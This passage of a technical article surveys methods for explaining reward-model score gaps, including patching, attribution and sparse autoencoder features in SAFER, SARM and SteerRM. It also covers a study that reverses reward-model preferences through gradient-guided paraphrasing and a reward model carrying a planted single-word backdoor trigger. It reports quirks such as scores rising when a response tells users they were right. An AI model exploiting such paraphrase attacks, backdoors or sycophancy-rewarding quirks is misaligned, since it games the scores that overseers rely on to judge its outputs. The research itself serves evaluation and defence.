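- Activation patching replaces a block's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one, runs the rest of the network again, and records how much the score changes.

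Only patching is an intervention. Projection and attribution describe a computation without changing it.

Nadaf tested two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, on about 695 pairs of responses each. The pairs came from the RewardBench benchmark and covered helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. ArmoRM rates 19 qualities and combines the ratings with weights that depend on the prompt. Subtraction still works because two responses to one prompt share weights. However, Nadaf used a plain average of the 19 directions, which only approximates ArmoRM's weighting.

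In the Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM it reached that point earlier, at 64% to 78% on average, and the point varied much more between pairs. The model may already distinguish the responses in an early layer where the gap is small, because training fits w to the final hidden state and earlier layers may represent the same information differently.

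In the attribution results, the last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors to the score difference in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for both models and for each of the three categories that had 200 pairs.

Patching all 64 blocks took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for attribution, and Nadaf compared the two methods on only one pair per category. The table shows how well their rankings of the blocks agreed. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1:

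| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Attribution did not predict the effects of patching. For the Skywork model's helpfulness pair, the last MLP block had the largest attributed contribution (5.60), but patching the first MLP block had the largest effect (30.31). Patching the late blocks had almost no effect.

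We should expect some disagreement between attribution and swapping. Suppose an early block adds 1 to the gap, and a later block uses that output to add 4. Attribution gives them 1 and 4. Swapping the early block's output changes the gap by 5, because it also removes the later block's contribution, while swapping the later block's output changes it by 4. Nadaf also argues that a network can compensate for a missing late block through parallel paths.

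That argument does not work for the last MLP block, because only the normalisation and the final weights come after it. Swapping its output at the last token should change the score by roughly the attributed amount. The effect may have been near zero because the two responses had different lengths and the swap missed the last token. The change of 30.31 is also suspicious, since the average gap for helpfulness pairs was 6.4. A swap that changes the score by almost five times that gap has probably produced an internal state unlike that of either response. The library includes a check for such abnormal states.

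Nadaf recommends using attribution for exploration and patching for claims about causes, and acknowledges that one pair per category is a small sample. The six comparisons show that a large attributed contribution can be misleading, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

### Splitting the gap into features

Even a reliable list of important blocks would not say whether a response scored higher for its accuracy or its politeness. A network usually spreads such a concept over many numbers in the hidden state, and each number takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

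h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features. Training minimises the difference between the original hidden state and the rewritten one. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the texts where it is strong.

If the autoencoder reads the final hidden state, feature i contributes (its strength in A − its strength in B) × (w · dᵢ) to the gap. For example:

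| Feature | Strength in A | Strength in B | w · d | Contribution to A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Polite tone | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The features explain a gap of 1.4, mostly through the refusal. Politeness adds 1.2 to both scores, so it belongs in a list of features that raise A's score but not in a list of features that favour A over B. The rewritten hidden state always leaves something out, which can also affect the gap.

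Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used an autoencoder with 16,384 features to look for those related to safety. They trained reward models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters on roughly 102,000 comparisons, then ranked the features by

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

where hᵢ⁺ is feature i's total strength over all preferred responses, hᵢ⁻ is its total over all rejected ones, and C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all features. The constant keeps rare features from ranking too high. With C = 200, a feature with totals of 900 and 100 gets 0.67, while one with totals of 9 and 1 gets only 0.04. GPT-4o then rated how closely the top features related to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 of them.

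This ranking finds features that differ between preferred and rejected responses. It does not use the reward model's scores, so a feature it finds may have no influence on them. The feature names are also uncertain. GPT-4o described the top feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, but the feature's s of +0.59 means it was stronger in the preferred responses. It may respond to any mention of harm, including in refusals.

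Shi and colleagues tested the features by using them to edit the training data. They picked the pairs in which the preferred response looked safest by these features, swapped the labels of those pairs, and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench after swapping 5% of the labels:

| How they chose the pairs | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
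| No labels swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Choosing pairs by these features damaged safety but not ordinary chat. Removing the 4% of pairs that looked worst by these features raised safety accuracy by less than two points in either model. The features are therefore useful for finding comparisons that teach safety, but this does not establish that the original reward model used them to compute its scores.

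In a small steering test they call preliminary, Shi and colleagues multiplied the strength of one safety feature by five and rescored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The preferred responses' scores rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. These averages leave out the rejected responses. If their scores rose equally, the gaps between preferred and rejected responses did not change.

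### Reward models that score features directly

Another approach is to make the features part of the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, keep the first half of a language model's layers, attach an autoencoder there, and compute the reward as a weighted sum of feature strengths. They call the result SARM (it has nothing to do with the robotics model SARM2). The gap between two responses is then exactly

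r(A) − r(B) = Σ wᵢ × (zᵢ in A − zᵢ in B)

with nothing left over. In the largest version, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active for any response, so the sum has at most 384 nonzero terms.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name the features. Most of the weights have the signs one would hope for, such as +0.00080 for calculations and programming and −0.00088 for harmful actions and advice. But a feature named for ethical considerations, with a weight of +0.00071, is also active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The model may therefore be partly rewarding a stock closing line rather than ethical content. A reader can see how such a model calculates a score from its features, but still has to check what each feature responds to.

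To test whether they could control the scores, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. The scores of the preferred responses to safety prompts clearly rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly moved. That distribution included the rejected responses to the same prompts, so the gap between preferred and rejected responses probably widened. But it also included all responses to other kinds of prompts, which could hide a shift in the rejected safety responses.

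This design did not make the reward model less accurate. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model nearly twice its size and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the autoencoder with an untrained layer lowered the score to 68.4. Liu, Li and colleagues also use a sparse autoencoder in *SparseRM*, a lightweight reward model for settings with limited resources.

### Removing features to explain a score

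Removing a feature and scoring both responses again directly tests whether it affects the gap between their scores. Researchers did this in 2024 with a reward model of about 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons of chatbot responses. They trained autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features each. Testing every feature would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate each one's effect, picked the 300 most promising and removed those one at a time. They also noted that only relative reward matters.

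One feature was active when a response said "I don't know". In one pair of responses, removing it raised the preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The feature was not active in the rejected response, so that score did not change and the gap grew by 1.23. Other features led to odd preferences, which the researchers confirmed by editing responses. Web addresses lowered the score, while telling users they were right or adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised it.

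Removing the features usually eliminated only part of these effects. The researchers suspected that several features had the same function, and in one case removing a second feature closed most of the remaining gap. They searched only the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps, out of about 155,000. The reward model was also weak, so newer models may not score text so crudely.

A critic asked whether anyone needs autoencoders to find such habits, since developers already find them by reading high-scoring responses and editing them. The researchers replied that features can reveal side effects of an edit. For example, someone who shortens a response may also delete its final full stop, which would show up as a change in a punctuation feature. The experiment did not compare autoencoders with reading and editing.

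Features may also be easier to alter without side effects than raw hidden states. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) change autoencoder features to reduce a reward model's preference for well-presented responses over better ones, without retraining it. Suppressing values in the hidden state itself harms performance, which they attribute to concepts being entangled there.

### When a paraphrase reverses the preference

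Explaining one score gap carefully may still reveal little about how the model rates the content of the two responses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether rewording could reverse a reward model's preference. The study started with pairs the model ranked correctly and used gradients to find the five tokens in each response that most affected the score. GPT-4o was told to rewrite the text at those places while keeping the meaning. This continued until the preference reversed or 15 rounds had passed.

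The pairs came from Anthropic's data on harmlessness and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions for testing truthfulness:

| Reward model | Harmlessness: ranked correctly at first | Of those, reversed | TruthfulQA: ranked correctly at first | Of those, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 60.0% |
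| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 63.6% | 27.7% |

Poisoned-Reward-7B has a deliberately planted flaw that is unrelated to these paraphrases. Strong reward models can have this problem too. The Skywork model in the first row scored 87.0 on RewardBench 2 in the same study, well above SARM.

These figures come from a search for the worst wording, so they don't mean that a casual paraphrase would reverse 41% of preferences. Some rewrites may also have changed more than the wording. In one example, the better response to someone who feels good when drunk began "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and the rewrite began "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". A human judge might reasonably like the rewrite less.

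The study's hypothesis is that reward models rely on features that predict preferences in the training data but break easily when the wording changes. The evidence for this is mixed. On the harmlessness pairs, a classifier that used the differences in feature strengths between the two responses told reworded pairs from originals with 92% to 95% accuracy, compared with 51% to 56% for one that used the raw hidden states. But when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, accuracy for the one model tested fell from 95% to 73%, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

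Suppressing the 200 features that rose most in reworded text restored the right order in only 26% to 44% of the reversed harmlessness pairs. In Poisoned-Reward-7B it restored 35.4%, compared with 34.8% for suppressing 200 random features. For the planted flaw, which a single trigger word activates, suppressing the selected features restored 95.1% and suppressing random ones restored 14.1%. The selected features account for the trigger word's effect but not for the effect of paraphrasing. The study suggests that paraphrasing shifts features closely tied to legitimate meaning.

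So decomposing the score difference for a single pair explains the gap between two particular wordings. Averaging the gap over several ordinary paraphrases of each response is safer. Suppose A scores 0.6 higher than B on average, and each response's score varies across rewordings with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the gap is then √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, and if the scores are normally distributed, one randomly chosen wording of each response would put B ahead about 20% of the time. Averaging five paraphrases of each lowers that chance to about 3%.

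The same paraphrases can help check an explanation. If a refusal feature contributes about 2 points to the gap in every wording, it plausibly explains the preference, and removing it in each version would test that. If its contribution changes sign when "cannot" becomes "am unable to", the feature probably responds to the phrasing.
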